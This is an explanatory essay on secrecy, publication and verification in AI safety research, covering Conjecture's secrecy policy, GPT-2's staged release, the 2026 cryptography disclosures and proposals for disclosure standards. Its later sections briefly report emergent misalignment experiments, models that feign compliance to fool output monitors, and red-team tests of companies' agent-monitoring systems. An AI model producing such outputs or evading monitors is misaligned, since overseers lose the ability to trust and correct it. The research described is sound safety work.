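Conjecture, a London company founded to work on AI safety, published its internal secrecy policy in 2022, partly so that others could hold it to the rules. The policy covered only information that could speed up the development of artificial general intelligence, and specifically excluded information that was merely embarrassing. Only named individuals could know about a secret project. A private project could be shared with named groups, such as another safety organisation, and a public one with anybody. The coordinator, chief executive Connor Leahy, knew about every secret and private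 project.

People keep secrets from colleagues because leaks become more likely as more people know. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. If each has a 99% chance, it is about 74%.

Projects move between levels under these rules:

| Change | Who has to agree |
|---|---|
| Starting a project as secret | Anyone can request it, and the coordinator has to justify a refusal |
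| Secret to private | Every member of the project and the coordinator |
| Private to public | Every member of the project and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public or private to secret | The coordinator and usually the project leader, after the person proposing it has made the case |
| Public to private | Staff should avoid this, because anything dangerous enough to retract should probably be secret |

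Three Conjecture researchers studying how a model represents its goals might accidentally find a way to train it faster. If they ask to make the project secret, Leahy will normally accept. They can later share it with a second organisation if all three and Leahy agree. To publish it, all three must agree again and then consult outsiders. Conjecture was considering Yudkowsky, Christiano and Hubinger, among others, as these outside advisers.

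Conjecture's rules make it much easier to keep a project secret than to publish it. That is sensible if a leak would be catastrophic, but every project member can veto publication, so the most pessimistic person decides. The outsiders can stop a release but cannot demand one, and the candidates for that role were mostly prominent members of the same research community, who may share its blind spots. Conjecture also recognised that secrecy could be hard on its staff. Most of them socialised mainly with colleagues and talked about work, and Conjecture warned in the policy that people who felt isolated by secrecy were more likely to break it.

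Still, the policy has an advantage over MIRI's shorter description of its own policy. Outsiders can see who makes each decision and point out where the rules are likely to go wrong, without the organisation having to reveal any secret research.

### OpenAI's retreat from openness

OpenAI's founders expected early on that it would become less open. In January 2016, three weeks after announcing a laboratory that would encourage its researchers to publish, they discussed by email a blog post, *Should AI Be Open?*, which argued that sharing everything could help a reckless developer build a dangerous system. Ilya Sutskever replied to Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman that it would make sense to share less as advanced AI came closer. He wrote that the "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", though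 openness would help with recruitment for the time being. Musk answered, "Yup." OpenAI published these emails in March 2024, after Musk sued it.

The emails are evidence that safety was a reason for the retreat, since OpenAI had no product to protect in 2016. They also suggest that OpenAI was less than candid, because researchers who joined for its promise of openness did not know that the founders already considered it temporary. Bostrom had pointed out that a laboratory might get the benefits of openness early on and close later, when sharing became dangerous, but that a laboratory which keeps this option cannot credibly promise to share advanced AI with everyone.

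OpenAI announced the change in its Charter of April 2018, writing that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". Later that year, Axios reported Clark as saying that OpenAI was still in the early stages of putting this into practice. It was withholding much more by March 2023, when its technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, the computing power used and the training method, citing both competition and safety. Sutskever told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to become more important. OpenAI still released the weights of two language models in August 2025, but not those of its most capable ones.

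This history supports the suspicion that companies can use safety as a cover for commercial secrecy. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes the choice between open and closed development as often a strategic calculation, influenced by business models and regulation. As with Anthropic's redactions, outsiders can rarely tell which motive decided a single case, but they can learn something from the pattern of what a company withholds. A company motivated mainly by safety should still publish safety methods that give rivals little help, and should sometimes withhold results even when publishing them would be good for business. The safety explanation becomes hard to believe if the company withholds whatever would help competitors and publishes whatever attracts customers.

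Developers can also make their reasons easier to check without publishing everything. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) suggests explaining each publication or release decision and the principles behind it, allowing visitors into the laboratory, and opening particular systems to detailed examination. Even strong supporters of secrecy want some openness of this kind. Yudkowsky and Soares, whose institute withheld most of its own research, praised OpenAI for publishing its alignment plan. In *A challenge for AGI organizations*, a post by their colleague Rob Bensinger, they urged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish theirs. They thought OpenAI's plan was bad, but they could criticise it only because OpenAI had published it.

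## Does publishing AI research help misuse more than it helps defence?

Publishing research lets critics test it, but it can also help people who want to do harm. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) set out a way to compare how much publication helps deliberate misuse with how much it helps protection against it. Both worked at GovAI when it was still part of Bostrom's institute. Their framework leaves out other effects of publication, such as advancing science and letting outsiders see what laboratories are doing, so a paper that helps attackers more than defenders may still be worth publishing.

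### What attackers and defenders gain

How much publication helps attackers depends first on whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from each other. Researchers often add that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, but Shevlane and Dafoe do not count this argument, because everyone in a field could make it. They want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to make. That is a sensible way to set a norm, but a laboratory that delays alone gains only the time until the next group publishes.

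To use published research, attackers must also notice it, understand it and have whatever else the attack requires. Publication therefore makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe describe these people as being in a "Goldilocks zone", and who they are depends on what a laboratory releases. An insight helps capable groups that had nearly found it, code helps less skilled people, and trained weights help those who cannot afford to train a model.

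How much publication helps defenders also depends on whether they already knew about the weakness and whether they can fix it. A warning is most useful if a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody knew about this one, and least useful if the misuse is obvious. Publication may also bring more people to work on a fix, but that only helps if a fix is possible and can be widely adopted. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, because the only complete remedy was to replace the locks.

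The table applies these questions to a software flaw and to a method of generating persuasive text.

| Question | Flaw in a widely used program | Method of generating persuasive text |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have it anyway? | Often, since flaws are plentiful and easier to find than scientific discoveries | Some states might, but most fraudsters would not |
| Can attackers use it? | Easily, if someone also publishes code that exploits it | Easily with the trained model, but a paper alone demands skill and computing power |
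| Would defenders have it anyway? | Often not | Often, since large platforms employ AI researchers |
| Is there a fix? | Usually a patch, often within weeks, that removes the flaw | Only partial ones, such as detectors and wariness |
| Can the fix spread? | Quickly, through automatic updates | Slowly, since millions of people would have to change their habits |

The main difference, in the last two rows, is that a patch changes code nobody wanted to keep, while persuasive text exploits people's habit of trusting what sounds human, and that habit is otherwise useful. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the phone. A company could tell its staff never to trust a familiar voice, but that would make ordinary work harder.

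Software that detects machine-written text is the obvious technical defence, but attackers can use a published detector to discard whatever it catches. The researchers who developed Grover, a model built to write fake news for research, found that the articles left after such filtering were harder to detect, unless they then trained the detector on many of them.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They did not measure this. The framework also has no rule for combining the answers, so two people could agree on every row of the table and still disagree about whether to publish. The effect of publishing also varies within AI. A trick that makes a chatbot ignore its safeguards is more like a software flaw, because the developer can often block the trick on its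 own servers within days.

Even in software, publishing flaws may now favour defenders less than it did in 2020. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks using AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). If AI lets attackers exploit a flaw within hours of its publication, a patch that is ready in a week is of little benefit to a hospital that takes months to install it.

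### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any passage of text. It withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, reviews and comments. OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from computer security, where researchers tell a program's maker about a flaw before they tell the public.

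OpenAI released GPT-2 in four versions of increasing size. The smallest, with 124 million weights, came out immediately. One with 355 million followed in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Meanwhile, OpenAI looked for misuse and let outside partners study the larger versions. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. But when OpenAI released the full model, it reported no strong evidence that anyone had misused GPT-2.

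OpenAI had also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but considered it too inaccurate to use alone. For example, if the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and 100 of 10,000 posts came from a machine, it would catch 95 of those but flag 495 posts by people. About five in six of the flagged posts would then be human writing.

Many researchers thought the delay was pointless or a bid for publicity. Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, built and published their own version that August to show that a malicious group could do the same. Gokaslan pointed out that delays in disclosing software flaws often last only about a month. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, at first said that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published one, he said they were dangerous but that researchers needed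 access to them to guard against misuse.

The students' success shows that OpenAI's delay could not last, but the delay may still have achieved something, because the students needed six months, a lot of computing power and skills that most fraudsters lack. Once they published their model, though, fraudsters no longer needed those skills.

The lack of observed misuse of GPT-2 is weaker evidence than it seems. If ten propaganda campaigns had used the model, and investigators had a 10% chance of recognising each one, the chance of missing all ten would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Finding nothing would be only about three times as likely if there had been no campaigns. OpenAI also held back the full model for most of the period, and the delay may have prevented some misuse. Or GPT-2 may have written too badly to be worth using, in which case the lack of misuse is little evidence about better models.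 GPT-2 is weak compared with its successors, and holding it back was probably unnecessary, but nine months without a known incident weren't enough to show that.

### Open weights since GPT-2

OpenAI kept the weights of its next model, GPT-3, on its own servers, but other developers continued to release theirs. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted them online. That July Meta let almost anyone download the next version. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have since released the weights of far stronger models.

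Serious misuse followed, though not quite the kind OpenAI had predicted. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found thousands of illegal AI-generated images of child sexual abuse on a single forum and reported that offenders were using open image models. The propaganda OpenAI had feared also appeared. In May 2024 OpenAI said it had stopped five covert influence operations, linked to Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company, from using its models. None seemed to have gained much of an audience.

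OpenAI could find those operations because they used models running on its servers. Nobody can monitor what people do with model weights on their own computers, so a lack of reported misuse is less reassuring for an open model than for one that runs only on its developer's servers.

Developers now stage releases by choosing who gets access first, as well as which model comes out first. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of ability in cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would get its strongest abilities in that area at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI can cut off a tester who misuses Astra, which it could not do with GPT-2 once people had downloaded the model.

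### What researchers thought in 2019

Most machine learning researchers who answered a survey in the autumn of 2019, just before the full GPT-2 came out, supported some caution. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, emailed 3,030 people who had published at two leading conferences, and 524 of them (17%) completed at least part of the survey. Asked whether research institutions should practise pre-publication review, an assessment of possible harm before a result comes out, 59% agreed, 20% of them strongly and 39% somewhat. (These are shares of all respondents.)

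The question described a serious discussion of the ethics of publishing and did not ask who should have the power to stop a paper, so respondents could support such a discussion and still want nearly everything published. 84% thought that researchers must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. This fits Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to consider each part of a release separately, but other researchers often need the trained model to repeat an experiment.

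Respondents were less cited than non-respondents and more likely to work at universities. Those who already knew about AI safety, or wanted it to have higher priority, were more likely to support review. Dafoe also co-wrote this study, and Open Philanthropy helped fund both it and the framework. The answers show what respondents thought three years before ChatGPT was released.

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the two conferences, tried something similar. It required authors to describe how their work might affect society, and it rejected four papers on ethical grounds after ethics advisers reviewed them.

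### The bird flu papers

Biologists faced the same choice in 2011, with more lives at stake. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each made a form of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

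The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the American government, reviewed both papers. In December 2011 it recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but omit the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The following month, 39 flu researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay, partly because nobody had a workable way to give the details only to the scientists and health officials who needed them.

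In March 2012 the board examined revised versions of both papers and changed its mind. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's in full. The new version of Fouchier's paper made it clearer that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

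The researchers extended their pause to a year, which gave governments time to write rules. The United States began to require reviews of risky experiments that it funded and set conditions for funding further work of this kind on H5N1. The delay in publication also let the reviewers correct a misunderstanding about how deadly the modified virus was. The pause did not keep the methods secret, but the researchers had not intended it to.

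The papers had some defensive value, but it was limited. Health officials could look for the same mutations in wild viruses and start making a vaccine earlier if they found them. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, which removes one of the main ways publication protects people. Flu vaccines exist, but producing enough of a new one takes months. But few people in 2012 had the skills and equipment to use the methods for harm.

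No attack based on either paper is publicly known, but this is very weak evidence that publishing them was safe, because such attacks would be rare anyway. If publication had created a 1% chance of an attack each year, there would still be an 87% chance of seeing none in 14 years.

### The cryptography findings of 2026

Cryptographers normally publish attacks, because people trust a system more once it has withstood them. Anthropic followed this custom in July 2026 with *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which describes attacks that Anthropic's model found on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a shortened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack threatened a system in use. HAWK's designers withdrew it before anyone depended on it, which is how publication is supposed to help defenders.

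Outsiders could also check the HAWK result easily. As *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains, anyone could run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see within hours whether it recovered the keys. The AES attack is harder to check because it is far too slow to run. A computer can verify a formal proof of such a result, but experts still have to confirm that it proves the right statement.

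Anthropic was more cautious with its next results, which concerned lattices. These mathematical structures are behind two of the new "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers. Anthropic shared drafts with the American government and a group of outside cryptographers before publishing four papers on 30 November. Rumours of a catastrophe spread in the meantime. thezvi, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, recounts that a businessman who had been briefed posted a scrambled version of one paper's title, which others decoded the next morning.

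The cryptographers reported on the day of publication that the attack fell far short of breaking the standards. One of them, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, said in ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not be nearly enough. One critic blamed Anthropic's secrecy for needless panic. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, thought commentators should have waited. The dispute about the danger ended quickly because everyone could read the papers.

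On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said jointly that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the American government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms, describe their methods or give the exact dates of the discoveries. They also said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the American post-quantum standards.

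The American government had already acted on the findings. On 2 December the National Security Agency warned of a significant threat and urged organisations to adopt the new standards. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms in current use, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. He gave no specifics. The head of the security firm Cloudflare said his company knew what the discovery was but could not yet give all the details, according to LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists*.

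Everyone else had to take the main points on trust. They could not check which algorithms were weak, how much computing power an attack would need, or whether the public was really in no immediate danger. Without the dates, they also could not check whether the companies had reported the weaknesses promptly.

If a company discovers a cryptographic attack that is practical to run, it can prove that the attack works without explaining how. Outside cryptographers would create a test key, and the company would recover the key. But this would reveal which algorithm was weak, and the method would not work for an attack that is not yet practical.

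The secret soon began to leak anyway. Several cryptographers suspected from the wording of the American warning that the affected standard was P-256, which websites use to prove their identity, according to CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning*. By 4 December Google and Mozilla had announced that they were moving away from P-256, though neither company said that anyone had broken it.

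Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* says that nobody had told Mozilla the nature of the discoveries, so it assumes that well-resourced states may now be able to break at least one widely used system. Where the new standards are unavailable, Mozilla plans to favour a stronger relative of P-256. If the real weakness is elsewhere, it will have put some of its effort into the wrong problem. Withholding the details harms defenders mainly by creating this risk of misdirected effort.

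Still, the case for withholding the methods was much stronger here than with GPT-2. A fix already existed, and defenders could install it without knowing how the attack worked, so publishing the methods would have helped attackers far more than defenders.

### How long a secret has to last

Delaying publication is most useful if defenders can finish protecting themselves before attackers learn what was withheld. Fixing an ordinary software flaw may take a few weeks, but replacing cryptography takes years. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their own systems to new cryptography in the first half of 2027, but under Britain's timetable the most important services have until 2031 and everyone else has until 2035.

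Suppose, purely for illustration, that each month there is a 3% chance that a hostile group discovers the same weakness. The chance that it does so within seven months, by the end of June 2027, is

1 − 0.97⁷ ≈ 0.19.

By the start of 2031, 49 months after the announcement, the chance is 1 − 0.97⁴⁹, or about 78%. The same secret could therefore last long enough to protect an organisation that moves quickly, but not one that keeps to the official timetable.

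The true rate could be higher. Two companies found weaknesses separately, and in July a second team attacked HAWK with a different method and a different company's model, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026). The companies say that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They had a reason to say so, because the National Security Agency had reportedly asked them to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). But their argument also implies that others may discover what the companies are keeping secret.

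Defenders have made uneven progress. Whitehouse said that 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection, and Mozilla reported the same for 52% of the secure connections that Firefox opens. But Mozilla also said that no publicly trusted authority yet issued post-quantum versions of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. A delay also cannot protect messages that an attacker has already recorded under the old encryption and can decrypt later.

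OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 gave researchers time to study detectors and warn people. But unlike a software flaw, readers' trust in fluent writing cannot be patched, so a longer delay would have postponed the problem without solving it.

If attackers find the weakness in cryptography, the public may not learn of it for a long time. Forging a website's certificate can leave evidence, because browsers check public logs of certificates, but decrypting recorded messages leaves none. A state that could decrypt them would want to keep that secret. Britain read German military messages throughout much of the Second World War and kept this from the public until the 1970s.

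## Can other researchers check the field's findings?

Most AI safety research is public. Whether other people can check it depends on what the authors release with it and whether anyone looks for mistakes.

### Where safety research appears

Journal editors send a paper to expert referees, who may ask for months of changes before it is published. In machine learning, the big annual conferences review papers faster, with several reviewers reading each one within weeks. Journal and conference reviewers judge the reasoning but rarely rerun the experiments. Many AI papers first appear as preprints on the server arXiv, whose moderators check that a paper is scholarly and on topic but do not referee it. On forums such as LessWrong, readers comment and vote on posts after publication. Companies choose what checks their own reports go through.

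In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that the share on safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The model read only titles and abstracts, and its definition of safety covered only highly capable systems, so a broader definition would give a higher share. About 94% of the safety papers relied on automated metrics, such as scores from a program or another AI model. Such experiments are inexpensive to repeat, but a repeat that uses the same metric will have the same faults.

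Conference papers are only part of the field's output. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed work, says it leaves out a significant portion of safety research, including discussions on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. The share of preprints varies greatly by topic. Among 112 studies of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) counted 36% journal articles, 31% preprints and 28% conference papers. Among 50 papers on the security of AI agents, *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) counted 37 preprints, ten peer-reviewed papers and three laboratory publications. Safety cases come from older branches of engineering with established journals, while 31 of the 50 agent papers date from 2025.

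Some company research never reaches a scholarly database. Strauss and colleagues had to collect papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites because the database they used omits them. Searching company websites can also miss research. A commenter on the LessWrong post *How much of AI labs' research is safety* pointed out that Anthropic publishes many safety results only on a separate blog, which the post's count had apparently missed.

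Unreviewed work also reaches governments. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments about AI sent to American agencies. Preprints made up roughly half of the research that commenters cited, and commenters of every type used them. Many of these preprints may be sound, but officials reading the comments have no easy way to tell which ones are.

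### The case for publishing informally

Supporters of forums and preprints argue that peer review is too slow for AI. A paper that spends a year with a journal may describe models that nobody uses any more. Forum comments appear within hours, and everyone can read the criticism and the author's reply, whereas journals usually keep referees' reports private. Forums are free and don't require a university post, which matters in a field where many people work at small charities or are changing careers. Researchers can also post a failed experiment or a half-finished idea that no journal would take.

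The weakness of forum posts is that nobody has to read them critically. A famous author's post may get a hundred comments and a newcomer's none, while even mediocre peer review guarantees a few readers whose job is to find faults. *Methodology*, from a large 2025 review of technical safety research, reports that a search for critiques of each line of work found technical ones to be "somewhat rare", but admits that the search probably missed many. Researchers can also post a result immediately and submit it to a journal later.

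### One finding from experiment to citation

In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues published a preprint on a finding that researchers call emergent misalignment. They had trained OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose weights are not public, on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humans. It did this about a fifth of the time on a small set of selected questions. The team also found a weaker effect in a model with open weights.

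Other researchers soon repeated the result. In June 2025, four months after the original preprint, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the effect in open models with as few as half a billion weights, using different training data, such as bad medical advice. Their models gave coherent answers 99% of the time, compared with 67% for the earlier open model, which made the bad answers easier to interpret. OpenAI's researchers found the effect in their company's models the same month. *Nature* published a version of the original paper in January 2026, eleven months after the preprint, which many others had already cited. Turner and Soligo's team belonged to the same research community as the original team, but used its own data and models, so it was unlikely to have repeated a simple mistake.

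They could do this because the first team had released so much. The table compares that case with common practice, as described in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) and *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (Help Net Security, 2026), which summarises a Stanford report.

| What an outsider needs | Emergent misalignment | What companies and evaluators often withhold, and usual reasons |
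|---|---|---|
| Model version | GPT-4o on OpenAI's servers, and an open model | The exact version tested, for commercial or security reasons |
| Prompts | Public | Test questions and jailbreaks (prompts that defeat safeguards), to keep them from attackers and out of training data |
| Data | Public | Training data and reward models, for commercial, legal or privacy reasons |
| Code | Public | Training code, mainly for commercial reasons |
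| Scoring rules | Public instructions for an AI judge | Instructions to raters and the reasons for a pass mark, often without explanation |
| Computing budget | Small, especially for the later models | The amount used, for commercial reasons |

Evaluators have good reason to hide test questions, because if the questions are on the web, a later model may learn the answers in training and score well from memory. But outsiders cannot judge the quality of hidden questions. They also can't easily tell whether the secrecy worked, because according to Vishwarupe and colleagues, no major developer adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with the tests. Evaluators could help by publishing a sample of the questions and releasing old ones once they have replaced them.

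Missing scoring rules are harder to excuse, since they seldom help an attacker and can change the result completely. One of Vishwarupe and colleagues' examples is a claim that a model refuses 94% of harmful prompts. Suppose that each prompt has a 6% chance of getting a harmful answer on any one attempt, and that attempts are independent. If the tester allows ten attempts, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

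1 − 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.46.

Two companies with equally safe models could report failure rates of 6% and 46% if they tried each prompt a different number of times. In practice the higher figure would usually be lower than 46%, because some prompts nearly always fail and others nearly always succeed. Still, readers cannot compare the two rates without knowing how many attempts each company made.

Outside researchers have found measurement problems in published comparisons. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Alexandra Chouldechova and others, who found that differences between methods of attacking models often come from how researchers measured success and not from the attacks. They also cite work by Panfilov and colleagues on models that pretend to comply with a harmful request but give a useless answer. These answers fooled every monitor tested that looked only at the model's output, so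 an automated judge could count a harmless answer as dangerous. Both papers correct a way of measuring that many safety studies share, which is arguably more useful than correcting a single study.

Vishwarupe and three Oxford colleagues describe an "evidential inversion", in which the claims with the greatest consequences are the hardest to check. Researchers can often get the code, weights and a fixed test set for an ordinary image-recognition result, but may get only a few paragraphs of prose to support a claim that a model gives no significant help with biological weapons. The ranking is a judgement rather than a count, but it fits what evaluators have encountered.

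Some checks are possible only inside a company. In March 2026 a member of METR's staff spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October employees of METR and Redwood Research reported similar results from a similar exercise at OpenAI. In both cases people with no stake in the success of the safety measures tested them, but other outsiders cannot repeat the tests without the same access, and companies may redact the reports.

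### A proposal to separate evidence from danger

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes rules for publishing the evidence behind a safety claim while withholding whatever would help someone do harm. The rules are modelled on the drug industry, where a company can keep its manufacturing method secret and still publish the trial plan and the side effects, which doctors need to judge whether the drug is safe.

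In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%. The measure also misses checks made after publication. The emergent misalignment preprint would have counted as unchecked, although other teams confirmed its main finding within months.

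The proposal has four levels of disclosure:

| Level | What outsiders get |
|---|---|
| L0: public | Code, the evaluation method, overall results, and data where the law allows |
| L1: public with redactions | The same, minus prompts, weights or attack details that would add to a dangerous capability |
| L2: controlled access | Sensitive material, for vetted people who try to repeat or break the result |
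| L3: delayed release | At first only the existence of the material and the reason for withholding it |

A separate scale, T0 to T3, sets how much evidence a claim needs. Researchers doing exploratory work (T0) need only label their conjectures, list their uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. Those whose results are meant to steer other research (T1) should also publish a plan in advance, report failures and provide what others need to repeat the work. A claim that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failures (T2) needs independent verification and a report from people who tried to break it. The full set of rules applies to claims used to justify releasing a model or making policy (T3). The two scales are independent, so a T3 claim can rest on evidence that only vetted people see.

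A company might justify releasing a model with a T3 claim that, in tests, the model gave novices no significant help in making a biological weapon. The company might ask one group of volunteers to plan a laboratory task with the model and another to plan it with only a search engine, then have experts score the plans. It could publish the number of volunteers, the scoring method, the overall scores and the statistical analysis. Only vetted outsiders at level L2, perhaps at a state institute, would receive the tasks and the volunteers' answers. They would score the answers again and try harder to get dangerous help from the model. Readers would learn whether the outsiders agreed with the company, without seeing information that could help someone make a weapon.

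A committee would decide what to withhold. For a T3 claim, it would be a standing committee that keeps minutes. Its members would have to state who could misuse the material, how likely and how serious the harm would be, whether redaction or controlled access would be enough, which level applies, and when they will reconsider. They would sign a public log of the decision. Anyone could appeal, and a second committee with at least half new members would review the case. MIRI, by contrast, kept results internal by default and did not have to give outsiders a reason for withholding each one.

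Navaie lists the costs as paperwork, preparing the material, independent verification and coordination time, but gives no dollar estimate. One suggestion is that funders spend 5% to 10% of their safety-research budgets on attempts to refute important claims. For Coefficient Giving, which spent $157 million on technical safety in 2025, that would be about $8 million to $16 million a year. Delay may be a bigger problem for companies. If outsiders need three months to repeat a test and the company releases a new model in the meantime, they will have checked an outdated model. The committees would also need experts on weapons and AI who have no ties to the company, and there are few such experts.

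If only one company adopted the rules, it would take on these burdens while its competitors did not. Navaie therefore wants conferences, funders and regulators to require the rules. Conferences could fairly quickly change what academics do, but they have little influence over a company that publishes on its own website.

The evidence for the proposal is still thin. Navaie's team scored eight influential papers against the rules, and one author did most of the scoring. The team writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers, but their table shows half marks for two of the four groups and nearly half marks for another. Nobody has yet tested whether papers that follow the rules are right more often. Navaie acknowledges this and proposes trials.

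Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a simpler, three-tier scheme for papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. Authors would publish their evidence if that is safe, and show it to confidential reviewers if it is not. If confidential review is also impossible, they could mention the result but could not use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release. This closes a gap in Navaie's rules, which allow exceptions for dangerous information even when a claim is used to justify a release. It is probably the better rule for the most serious claims, because a company that will not show anyone its evidence would have to make weaker claims.

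### What companies let their staff publish

Outsiders cannot check research that a company never releases. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for staff to publish, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) describes a six-month embargo on certain papers and a rule that papers need several approvals. The embargo applied to "strategic" papers on generative AI, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One researcher could not imagine DeepMind now releasing the 2017 Google paper on transformers, the design used in nearly all of today's chatbots.

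Former staff said that DeepMind was most reluctant to share work that rivals could exploit or that made Google's Gemini models look bad. People who fear rapid progress may welcome it when a company holds back a new design, because that slows competitors. But withholding a result because it shows that Gemini is less safe than a rival would hide information the public needs. DeepMind told the newspaper that its changes preserved its teams' ability to publish. Without a count of rejected papers, outsiders can't tell how often either happened.

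At OpenAI the dispute was about economics. The economist Tom Cunningham left in September 2025 and wrote in a farewell message that his team was torn between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one colleague also left, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which draws on reporting by WIRED. Anonymous sources said that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing on job losses and preferred positive findings, such as a report that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

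Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in an internal message that the company should not avoid hard subjects, but that as the leading developer it was expected to take responsibility for outcomes as well as study them. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had suppressed research and said that it had expanded its economic work. OpenAI could have expanded that work while its managers became more selective about what to publish. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, gave a milder account when he left in October 2024, writing that so many people reviewed the company's output that it was hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him. The critical accounts come from people who left and do not establish that OpenAI blocked safety papers, but they are consistent with the former employee's description of legal and communications staff vetting research.

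### Publishing a surprising result

Cunningham joined METR, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. METR had recently found, in a randomised trial in 2025, that experienced software developers took longer to finish their work when they could use AI tools. METR had already published evidence that AI could do increasingly long tasks, and many of its researchers believed that AI was advancing quickly, so the result seemed to conflict with their views.

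In notes on how it communicates, METR (2025) explains that its staff considered playing down the slowdown and emphasising instead that developers overestimated how much AI helped them. That finding had stronger statistical support and was more likely to hold elsewhere. They decided against this because their own beliefs about AI might be wrong, and they would then have hidden evidence against those beliefs. They expected people to share the main graph without reading the paper, so they put the slowdown in its title, along with details of the developers and projects.

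This is METR's own account of its motives, but the published graph supports it. METR also admits in the notes that it should have been clearer about the limits of an earlier result in places such as the blog post. It had measured the length of tasks that AI can complete, using software tasks that a program can score. METR discussed this limit at length in the paper, but many readers took the result to apply to every kind of task. Anyone could have checked the measurement and found it sound, but the broader claim that people repeated would still have been wrong.

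### Transparency ratings

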